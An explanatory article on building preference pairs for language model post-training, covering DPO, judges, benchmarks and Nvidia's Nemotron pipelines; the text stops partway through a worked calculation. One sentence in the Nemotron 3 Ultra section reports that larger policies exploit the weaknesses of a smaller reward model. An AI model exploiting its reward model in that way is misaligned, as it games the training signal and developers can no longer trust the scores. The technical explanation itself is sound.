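# Building preference pairs from several intermediate models and from repeated samples of the best model

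## What a preference pair is and how a model learns from it

Preference training is a stage of language model development in which the model learns from comparisons. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the better response as chosen and the worse one as rejected. Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but a person or another model can often tell which of two answers is better. The two responses may come from different models or from one model sampled more than once, and that choice greatly affects what a model can learn from the pair.

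A language model starts out as a base model, a network with one skill: it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Given a question, it may simply carry on writing in the same vein. Post-training covers everything that developers do afterwards to turn this predictor into an assistant. The best-known recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. It has three steps:

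1. About 40 contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The fine-tuned model produced several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. From the rankings the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.
3. The language model wrote fresh responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

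The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

### From a prompt to a training example

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a simple example. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Lambert generated two responses by running GPT-4.5 once with the full prompt and once without the rule about the letter. The first poem opens with "Golden swimmer", the second with "In circles bright". A few lines of code can label the pair by checking the first letter of each sentence. The training example contains the full prompt, the first poem as the chosen response and the second as the rejected one. The stored prompt must include the rule, because without it the second poem would be an acceptable answer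 and the label would make no sense.

Most pairs instead come from running the same prompt more than once. A language model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so two runs usually give different responses. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine responses at a time and split each ranking into all possible pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Each response appears in several of these pairs. When the team shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (it memorised the data) after a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt together in one training step.

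A preference label leaves out a lot of information. Lambert notes that early work at the AI company Anthropic recorded people's preferences on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to "A" or "B" for training. The label "chosen" also means only that a response is better than the other one in the pair, so a response to a maths problem can be chosen even when both are wrong.

### Turning comparisons into a loss

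To learn from such labels, a training method needs some link between the quality of two responses and the chance that one beats the other. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of the two responses, which are quality scores that nobody observes directly, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Developers train a reward model by adjusting it to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every reward would not change the probabilities, since the formula uses only the difference between rewards.

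Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Two terms come first. The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen model, normally the supervised fine-tuned one, from which training discourages the policy from drifting. Step 3 of RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a constant $\beta$ times a measure of its distance from the reference policy (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). The best possible solution has a known form:

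$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the reference policy's probability for response $y$ to prompt $x$, boost it according to the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that all the probabilities add up to 1. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so in practice it is far too expensive to compute. But the equation also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

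$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

and the troublesome last term depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from another for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, here for a single pair:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

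The chosen response is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "loser"). The log-ratio of a response, $s(y)$, is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. It is positive if the response is more probable under the policy than under the reference policy, and negative if it is less probable. The margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios.

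Before training, the policy and the reference policy are the same model, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, the chosen response is about 7.4 times as probable as it was at the start, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, the sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.622, and the loss is $-\log 0.622$, about 0.474.

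Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, in proportion to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. For this pair, that factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.378. It keeps shrinking as the policy ranks a pair correctly by a wider margin, and it is larger for pairs the policy ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. With the constant $\beta$ set to 1, the same two log-ratios would give a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007, and the pair would barely change the policy any further. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment.

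If the log-ratios are instead −5 and −10, the margin is again 0.5 and the loss again 0.474, although the chosen response has become far less probable than it was at the start. This is because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so if both responses open with the same sentence, that sentence contributes equally to both log-ratios and cancels. Other shared features also tend to cancel, though less exactly. If both responses contain the same factual error, for example, the pair creates little pressure against it. If the chosen response is correct and also twice as long as the rejected one, training may reward correctness, length or both, and that pair alone cannot separate them. The choice of which two responses to compare therefore largely determines what the model can learn.

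### Where the responses come from and who judges them

Post-training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved states of the model at different points in its training, and any of them can generate responses. Data is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained and off-policy if it comes from any other model. In reinforcement learning, the strict definition also requires every update to use responses from the most recent version of the policy. Lambert observes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely and also count responses from closely related models in the same family as on-policy.

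DPO falls between these. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, both responses come from the reference policy, which is also the policy's starting point, so the data is on-policy at first and gradually becomes less so as the policy changes. Many developers instead use a public dataset whose responses came from unrelated models. When the original model was not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their reference policy on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classes standard DPO as offline, because it works from a fixed dataset, and classic RLHF as online, because it generates new responses as it trains. DPO is attractive mostly because it keeps only two models in memory, while RLHF keeps four.

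Something also has to decide which response is better. There are four kinds of judge.

**People** are the original standard, and they often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair were equally hard, that rate would mean each contractor picked the better response about 84% of the time.

Reward models cost little to run once trained. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were not in the training data 69.6% of the time, slightly below the rate at which contractors agreed with each other.

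Language models can read both responses and name the better one. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared verdicts on responses from six models of very different strength. Leaving out comparisons in which either side declared a tie, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. In a harder test, the team sampled GPT-3.5 twice on each question and showed the judge both answers, then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24%. Both judges are long out of date, but the test is still relevant because some methods for building pairs also produce two samples from one model. The standard remedy is to ask in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree.

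**Automatic checks** compare a final answer with the known solution, run a program's tests or, as with the goldfish poem, look for the letter g. They are the most consistent of the four, but they only work where a program can test for success.

### Three benchmarks

Much of the research on preference pairs reports its results on the same three tests, all of which use a language model as judge:

- MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions; GPT-4 scores every answer out of 10, and the result is the average over the 160 turns.
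- AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions; a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's own, and the result is a win rate, which in the length-controlled version estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.
- Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts from real users; the judge compares each answer with that of a fixed baseline model, in both orders.

The length correction is needed because a model can raise its plain win rate by giving longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the same GPT-4 model to be concise and then to be as detailed as possible, and its plain win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then set the length term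 to zero. With the correction, the model's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%.

The tests also differ in how well they distinguish between similar models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, took 20 leading models and counted the pairs of models whose confidence intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs, length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2% and MT-Bench only 22.6%, so a small gain on MT-Bench is weak evidence that a model has improved. On all three tests, a model that learned from pairs labelled by GPT-4 may do well with a GPT-4 judge partly because it has learned that judge's preferences.

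### Preference pairs in current post-training

Since 2024 a good part of post-training has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as replacing RLHF's learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based check of the answer. Preference pairs are still used, usually after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, gives this order, and *WildTrace* (2026) describes fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical components of a modern recipe.

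*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, has the clearest public numbers. It gives the scores of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after each stage. The last column shows Olmo 3.1, whose reinforcement learning ran about three times as long.

| Test | Fine-tuning | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
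| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO helped with maths and programming and greatly raised the score on AlpacaEval, which is based entirely on a judge's preferences. Reinforcement learning then produced most of the improvement on checkable instructions, but by the end of the longer run the AlpacaEval gain was gone, though it survived in the 7-billion-parameter model. Ettinger and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning gained more when it started from the DPO model than from the model that had only been fine-tuned. This is probably the best current argument for keeping the preference stage in a reasoning model.

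Some recipes leave out the DPO stage. Ettinger and colleagues note that most earlier open reasoning models used only some of the three stages. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, has no DPO stage for open-ended quality. It instead runs reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, so that the policy learns from its own fresh responses rather than a fixed dataset. Such a recipe still uses comparisons, but in the data used to train the reward model.

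## A documented example: Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B

In June 2024 Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B, a family of open language models with 340 billion parameters. The family has a base model, a reward model and an assistant, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how Nvidia trained the assistant on preference pairs, some drawn from the responses of different models and others from several samples of a single model. Language models wrote over 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training. People contributed about 20,000 examples. Nvidia used half of these for supervised fine-tuning and the other half, the HelpSteer2 dataset, for the reward model and preference training.

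### From prompts to labelled pairs

Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral AI, generated the synthetic prompts. The team asked it for broad topics, then for subtopics, then for questions about each one. The questions were usually very short, so the team had Mixtral rewrite them with more detail. Some prompts also carry an instruction that a program can check, such as to write exactly three paragraphs. Others include an earlier exchange, so that the model being trained is also trained to answer follow-up questions.

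The team also added real user requests from two public collections of chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, and problems from the training portions of GSM8K and MATH, two sets of maths questions with known answers. On average, Nvidia's reward model rated Mixtral's answers as less helpful for the LMSYS requests than for the synthetic questions, so the real requests were probably harder.

For each prompt, Nvidia generated responses with "multiple random intermediate models". An intermediate model is a checkpoint or trial version made before the final model. Two responses from different models form a cross-model pair. Nvidia used several models to give the policy a diverse set of responses to learn from. In its report, Nvidia does not name the models or say how many it used.

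The team also built what it calls more challenging examples by taking several random generations from a single model, the one that scored best on MT-Bench. Two answers from the same strong model are likely to be close in quality, so the policy has to learn finer distinctions. They can also be far apart, for instance when one solves a maths problem and the other gets it wrong. Nvidia did not publish the share of same-model pairs in the data or any measure of how close the responses were.

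The team then labelled the responses in three ways. Where they could check an answer against a known solution or with a Python program, they marked a correct response as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. For everything else, early versions of the dataset used a language model as the judge, and the team checked that its verdict stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. Later versions used Nvidia's own reward model, which was much better at telling similar responses apart.

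In the last step, Nvidia filtered the pairs to keep the policy from imitating poor responses. The chosen response in a correctly labelled pair is better than the rejected one but can still be poor. Where no known answer existed, the team used the reward model to select pairs whose chosen response was good. This left 160,000 pairs for DPO.

### Four passes of preference training

Nvidia ran DPO once over the 160,000 pairs in batches of 256, for a total of 625 updates. It tried values of $\beta$ between 0.0003 and 0.003, far below the range that Rafailov and colleagues had explored, so the policy could drift far from the reference policy. Nvidia also added a loss term that trains the policy to imitate the chosen response, partly because it had seen the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fall during DPO.

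Three further passes followed, using a dataset of 300,000 pairs and a less strict filter. These passes used Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), a variant of DPO that takes into account how much better the chosen response is. Each started from the previous pass's model and also used that model as the new reference policy, so the policy could move further from its starting point than in a single pass.

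In a 2024 post on his blog Interconnects, Nathan Lambert counts these as four rounds of preference training, compared with five for Meta's Llama 2 and six for Llama 3.1. But the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes a single set of 300,000 pairs and does not mention generating new responses between the RPO passes. If a round means generating responses, labelling them and training on them, the three RPO passes probably do not count as three rounds.

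Nvidia measured the model after each stage:

| Test | Fine-tuning | DPO | RPO, pass 1 | RPO, pass 2 | RPO, pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (corrected) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

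The MT-Bench scores come from a corrected version of the test, because Nvidia found that 13 of the 30 reference answers for reasoning, maths and coding were wrong. Scores on the corrected version are about 0.8 points lower on average than on the original.

DPO had little effect, while the first pass of RPO raised the IFEval score by 16.5 points. Nvidia reports that the model kept improving with further passes, though its HumanEval score fell in the second and its MT-Bench score fell in the third. Part of the IFEval gain may have come from training prompts that resembled the test, since the team wrote its prompts with checkable instructions using templates from the paper that introduced IFEval.

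Nvidia writes that the challenging examples enable the model to "further improve itself". The table is not enough to confirm this, because it compares whole stages of training. Between the DPO column and the first RPO column, Nvidia changed the loss, nearly doubled the dataset, relaxed the filter, replaced the reference policy and reduced the weight of the imitation term. Any of these changes could have produced the gain, and no two columns differ only in whether the data included same-model pairs.

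A proper test of the claim about hard examples would require training two copies of one checkpoint with the same prompts, judge, loss and number of pairs. One copy would be trained only on cross-model pairs, and the other on a mix of cross-model and same-model pairs. The report contains no such experiment, so the claim is only a plausible opinion from people who built a good model.

Assessments of the model's quality also differ. In Nvidia's own human evaluation on 136 prompts, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct won 28.2% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model from November 2023, tied 46.6% and lost 25.2%. Lambert estimated on Interconnects that Meta had probably spent at least $10–20 million on human preference data. He wrote that people did not generally consider the fine-tuning of Nvidia's model, which replaced most such data with synthetic data, to be as strong as Meta's.

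### Whose responses the model learned from

Nvidia took the same-model pairs from its best model on MT-Bench, which need not be the model in training, so the phrase "further improve itself" is not quite accurate if it means that the policy learned from its own responses. In the table, the fine-tuned model scores higher on MT-Bench than the DPO model that came after it, and the second RPO pass scores higher than the third, which Nvidia released. Nvidia could therefore easily have chosen an earlier model, or one from a different branch, to generate the responses. MT-Bench is also poor at separating similar models, so the "best" model may have scored highest by chance.

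Nvidia states that the preference data was "not generated from the reference policy". The data was therefore strictly off-policy, including the pairs with both responses from one model, though much of it might still count as on-policy in the looser sense Lambert describes. Nvidia gives this mismatch as one reason for the imitation term, which keeps the policy from moving far from the preference data.

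### The outer cycle and the question of a ceiling

Around the preference stage ran a larger loop, in which each new assistant generated the data for its successor. Nvidia calls this Iterative Weak-to-Strong Alignment, after research at OpenAI on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It went as follows:

1. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct generated conversations and preference data.
2. Nvidia used this data to train 340B-Interm-1-Base, a checkpoint from partway through the pretraining of its own base model. The result was an assistant, 340B-Interm-1-Instruct.
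3. That assistant generated a new set of data, which Nvidia judged to be of higher quality.
4. The new data turned a second base checkpoint, 340B-Interm-2-Base, into 340B-Interm-2-Chat.

The first 340B assistant surpassed Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the model that had generated its synthetic training data. Nvidia concludes from this that "the teacher model does not impose a ceiling on the student model".

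Nvidia ran the loop in parallel with pretraining, so the base model and the dataset changed together. Separating their effects would require training both base checkpoints on both datasets, but the sequence above only pairs the first checkpoint with the first dataset and the second checkpoint with the second. Nvidia states that a stronger base model helps when the data stays the same, and that better data helps when the base model stays the same. But the tables in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* have no scores for either comparison, or for the two intermediate assistants.

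Nvidia gives much of the credit to the base model. 340B-Interm-1-Base was already better than Mixtral's base model, and the team says this enabled the assistant built on it to overtake Mixtral's assistant. That is much less surprising than a model surpassing its teacher through the teacher's data. A base model has most of its knowledge before fine-tuning begins, and a weaker model can still provide usable examples of how an assistant should answer. The student also learned from more than its teacher, since known solutions and a reward model trained on human annotations helped determine which generated responses it should prefer.

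So the cycle is good evidence that a weaker model's data can be good enough to train a stronger model, but weak evidence that repeating the cycle improves a model whose base stays fixed.

### What Nvidia kept and what it replaced

By December 2025, Nvidia no longer relied on a stored set of preference pairs to train the assistant itself. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a model with about 30 billion parameters, describes supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, RLHF, and a second round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the RLHF stage, the current version of the model writes 16 responses to each prompt. They are compared by a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about two responses before scoring each one and ranking the pair. Nvidia built the reward model by training Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B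 on human preferences and synthetic safety data.

Nvidia arranges the 16 responses in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons per prompt instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response is compared twice, once in the first position and once in the second, and its reward is based on its average score. Nvidia still compares several samples from one model, but the samples now always come from the model in training, and their scores feed directly into reinforcement learning.

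Nvidia also tried DPO on the same model. The team took 2,000 maths and science problems, had the model write 32 solutions to each, and formed about 50,000 pairs. The labels depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the model had tried to call a tool, such as a Python interpreter, when none was available. After only 50 updates, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 84.6% on the AIME 2025 maths competition and from 65.2% to 69.2% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The rate of calls to non-existent tools on GPQA fell from 8.3% to 0.7%.

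This experiment isolates the effect of same-model pairs far better than anything in the 2024 report, because one checkpoint wrote all the solutions and Nvidia measured the same model before and after training. It does not compare them with cross-model pairs, however, and its labels are based on checkable answers rather than judgements of quality. Nvidia left DPO out of the released model because reinforcement learning already gave comparable results.

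*Nemotron 3 Nano* also kept the practice of sampling from several models, but used it to teach the reward model about safety. The team generated responses with five open models, then paired a safe answer to a harmful request with an unsafe one, and a helpful answer to a harmless request with a needless refusal.

Intermediate models returned in a new role in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which covers a model with 550 billion parameters. Here Nvidia trained more than ten specialist models, for areas such as software engineering, search and chat, and merged their skills into one student. In this method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the relevant specialist grades every token of it:

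$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token that the student generated at position $t$, and $s_t$ is the prompt plus the student's earlier tokens. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the signal is +1.10 and the token becomes more probable. If the teacher would have given it 0.05, the signal is −1.39. A preference label, by contrast, is a single judgment about two whole responses. Nvidia ran this process twice and started some of the second set of teachers from the first run's student. In 2024 the intermediate models generated the responses that the policy learned from, whereas here they only score what the student has generated.

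Nvidia still uses pairwise comparison to train the chat specialist. It had noticed that larger policies increasingly exploit the weaknesses of a smaller reward model, so it built a new generative reward model from Ultra. For fine-tuning on chat, the team sampled several responses from GLM-5, another developer's model, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. According to Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、AIモデル「Nemotron 3.5」シリーズを拡充* (2026), Nvidia has since distilled Ultra into a smaller model in the newer Nemotron 3.5 family.

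The science and maths specialist gives better evidence than the 2024 cycle on whether a student can surpass the model that wrote its data, because its base model did not change. Nvidia fine-tuned the student largely on solutions by DeepSeek V4 Pro, then applied reinforcement learning. The student's score on IMOAnswerBench, a test of olympiad mathematics, rose from 84.5 to 92.5, against 88.0 for DeepSeek's model. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many fields, it rose from 25.6 to 32.1 but stayed below DeepSeek's 34.5. On the other four tests the two models scored within one point of each other, a difference Nvidia treats as noise. A student can evidently surpass the model that wrote its data, at least on one test. It is again unclear how much of the improvement came from the data, because the team kept only correct solutions to the maths problems and the reinforcement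 learning added gains of its own.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* also reports that specialist models with very different training did not merge well into one student. Nvidia suspects that a teacher's grades are unreliable when the student's responses are very unlike its own, so it added a short round of fine-tuning beforehand to bring the student and teacher closer together.

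## Sampling candidate responses from several models

To make cross-model pairs, a developer keeps a pool of models, runs each prompt through two or more of them, and has a judge compare the responses. Nvidia published few details of the pool behind Nemotron-4 340B. But other developers have reported which models they used, how many responses they compared per prompt and how often they replaced the models, though they give much less evidence that the variety improved the model they trained.

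### From a pool to a set of pairs

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used a simple version of the procedure with 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. For each of about 64,000 instructions, four of the models were chosen at random to respond, and GPT-4 scored the responses. Each model therefore answered about 24% of the instructions.

Human judges usually compare fewer responses at a time. Nvidia generated four per prompt for its HelpSteer dataset. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) cut this to two for its successor, *HelpSteer2*, to reduce the mental load on annotators and improve the quality of their ratings. The two responses to a prompt always come from different sources in HelpSteer2, which Nvidia used for Nemotron-4's reward model.

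The developer also has to choose a temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the more likely token rises to 94%, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to 67%. Higher temperatures therefore give more varied responses, but also more mistakes.

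*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of open models, describes sampling the two responses to a prompt from two variants of the model and varying the temperature. Meta also found that the best temperature changes during training, so one that suits one model in a pool may be wrong for another. When it drew between 10 and 100 responses from a model that had been through RLHF, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the highest reward. For Llama 3, Meta generated some of the multilingual fine-tuning data in early rounds at random temperatures between 0.2 and 1. Higher temperatures gave more creative answers, but the model sometimes switched languages unnecessarily, and Meta settled on 0.6 for the final round.

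Changing the instructions is another way to get varied responses from the same models. Cui and colleagues wrote one principle for each of four qualities, such as honesty, and had GPT-4 write ten more for each quality. They then added a randomly chosen principle to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). For some of the HelpSteer2 responses, Nvidia used models that accept target values for traits such as verbosity, and picked the values at random.

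A large pool of models produces many responses that are nearly the same. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, had 65 models answer every prompt in a Chinese dataset, which gives 2,080 possible pairs per prompt. To reduce this number, they used the language model Qwen2-7B to convert each response into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content). They sorted the 65 embeddings into five clusters and kept the response closest to the centre of each, except that they always kept GPT-4's response from its cluster so that every prompt had at least one good answer. This left ten pairs per prompt, four of which include GPT-4's response.

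Clustering removes responses that look alike, but the remaining ones can still be equally good or equally wrong. Some developers therefore filter again after labelling. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators rated how strongly they preferred the better response on a four-level scale, and Meta trained only on pairs from the top two levels. In the project described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), workers chatted with a model and chose the better of two responses at each turn. Anthropic then discarded every comparison with the weakest preference rating on its scale.

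Developers can also decide in advance which models to pair. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where users compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. The organisers paired models of similar strength more often, because the outcomes of those comparisons were the most uncertain. This is efficient for ranking models, but training depends on the difference between two particular responses. Two models that are equally good on average can still give answers of very different quality to the same prompt.

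A pool of models goes out of date as the policy improves. Anthropic began with one model and later added a system that usually generated 16 responses and showed the worker the one a reward model scored highest. It then introduced a series of RLHF models, which it updated about once a week for around five weeks. Meta deployed new models for annotation after each round of Llama 3's post-training. For the version that reads images, Meta drew on a pool of its best recent models and updated the pool weekly.

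The reward model needs these updates because it has to score responses like those the current policy writes. It can also learn from older pairs, which still contain information about what people prefer. Older pairs are less useful for DPO because it changes the probabilities of the stored responses, which look less and less like the policy's own. Meta therefore trained Llama 3's reward model on all the preference data it had at the time, but used only the latest batches for DPO.

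### Checkpoints, siblings and unrelated models

Successive checkpoints of one training run are the easiest models to add because the developer already has them. For the reward model in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba sampled responses at different temperatures from many Qwen checkpoints, some taken after supervised fine-tuning, some after DPO and some after reinforcement learning.

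A pool like this covers a range of quality, so the reward model's training data includes both mistakes the policy used to make and ones it still makes. But checkpoints from one run share almost all their knowledge. If the base model never learned a fact, that fact will probably be missing from every response. If it learned something false, most responses will probably repeat it, so few pairs will correct it. Later checkpoints also tend to be better, so the checkpoint a response came from is often a good predictor of its label.

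**Sibling models** start from the same base but diverge through different data or training methods. For each Llama 3 prompt, Meta took one response from each of two models, and it trained some of these models on different data mixes to give them different strengths. Meta also made two specialists by branching off the pretraining run. The code specialist continued on a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code, and the multilingual specialist continued on a mix with 90% multilingual text. Meta then used each specialist to collect human annotations in its own field. That much extra pretraining can add new knowledge, while siblings that differ only in their post-training probably differ more in how well they use the knowledge they share.

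Apple built its pool around such differences. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, a report from 2024, calls the method an iterative teaching committee. It works as follows:

1. Apple assembles a committee of its latest promising models, trained with supervised fine-tuning, best-of-N fine-tuning, DPO and similar methods, or reinforcement learning. The best models from earlier iterations also join.
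2. People compare responses from the committee.
3. Apple updates its reward model with the new comparisons and trains a new set of models with all the methods.
4. The best of these form the next committee.

Apple found that fine-tuning on the best of several responses worked better for writing and following instructions, while methods that also learn from bad responses, such as DPO and reinforcement learning, worked better for reasoning skills like maths. To combine these strengths, Apple had every model in its committee generate several responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best one as training data for Apple's models. Suppose one model averages 8 out of 10 on maths and 6 on writing, another has the reverse scores, and half the prompts are maths. Using either model as the only teacher gives an average of 7, but choosing the better model for each prompt gives 8. Apple's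 small model for phones was trained on more than a million responses selected this way.

Models from different developers bring the most variety because they have different pretraining data. They can supply facts, formats and errors that a developer's own models would rarely produce. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of more than 40,000 human-judged comparisons, used 17 models from six developers and took the two responses to each prompt from different models. Seventeen models give 136 possible pairings, or about 300 comparisons for each if they are equally common. *IndoPref* (2025), a dataset of 4,099 comparisons in Indonesian, used only five models, which give ten pairings and about 410 comparisons for each. Nvidia's later safety data for Nemotron 3 Nano also came from a pool of models from different developers.

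The number of models in a pool can overstate its variety. Ten of the 17 models in UltraFeedback belonged to the LLaMA series, which began with Meta's open models, so they shared much of their pretraining. Legal terms also limit the use of unrelated models. According to the HelpSteer2 paper, several companies forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia chose models whose licences allow commercial use, and it needed a contract with Mistral to include two of them.

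HelpSteer2 falls between sampling from closely related models and sampling from unrelated ones. Three generations of Nvidia's own models, built on different base models, wrote 86.2% of the responses, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct wrote 7.9%, and human annotators wrote the other 5.9%. Nvidia's 22-billion-parameter models alone wrote 38.2% of all responses.

| Pool | Models | Responses compared per prompt | Updates |
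|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Its own, mostly with 52 billion parameters | 2, from one model or two | About weekly in the last phase |
| *Llama 2* | Variants of the chat model | 2, from two variants | With new versions of the model |
| UltraFeedback | 17, ten from the LLaMA series | 4, from four models | None |
| Llama 3 | Siblings, including specialists | 2, from two models | After each round; weekly for images |
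| Apple, 2024 | Latest models from several training methods, plus the best earlier ones | 2, from the committee | With each batch of data |
| HelpSteer2 | Three Nvidia generations, Mixtral and human writers | 2, from two sources | None after release |
| Qwen2.5 | Checkpoints from three training methods | Not stated | Not stated |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 17, from six developers | 2, from two models | None |
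| *TaP* | 65 | 5, selected from 65 | None |

### A worked example with two models

A small calculation shows what a second model does to the pairs. Suppose that every response has a true quality score and that each model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Model A averages 1 and model B averages $1-d$, so $d$ is A's lead. The difference between one response from A and one from B then has an average of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that A's response is better and the average size of the gap, whichever response wins, are

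$$P(\text{A wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{average gap} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/4} + d\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1\right]$$

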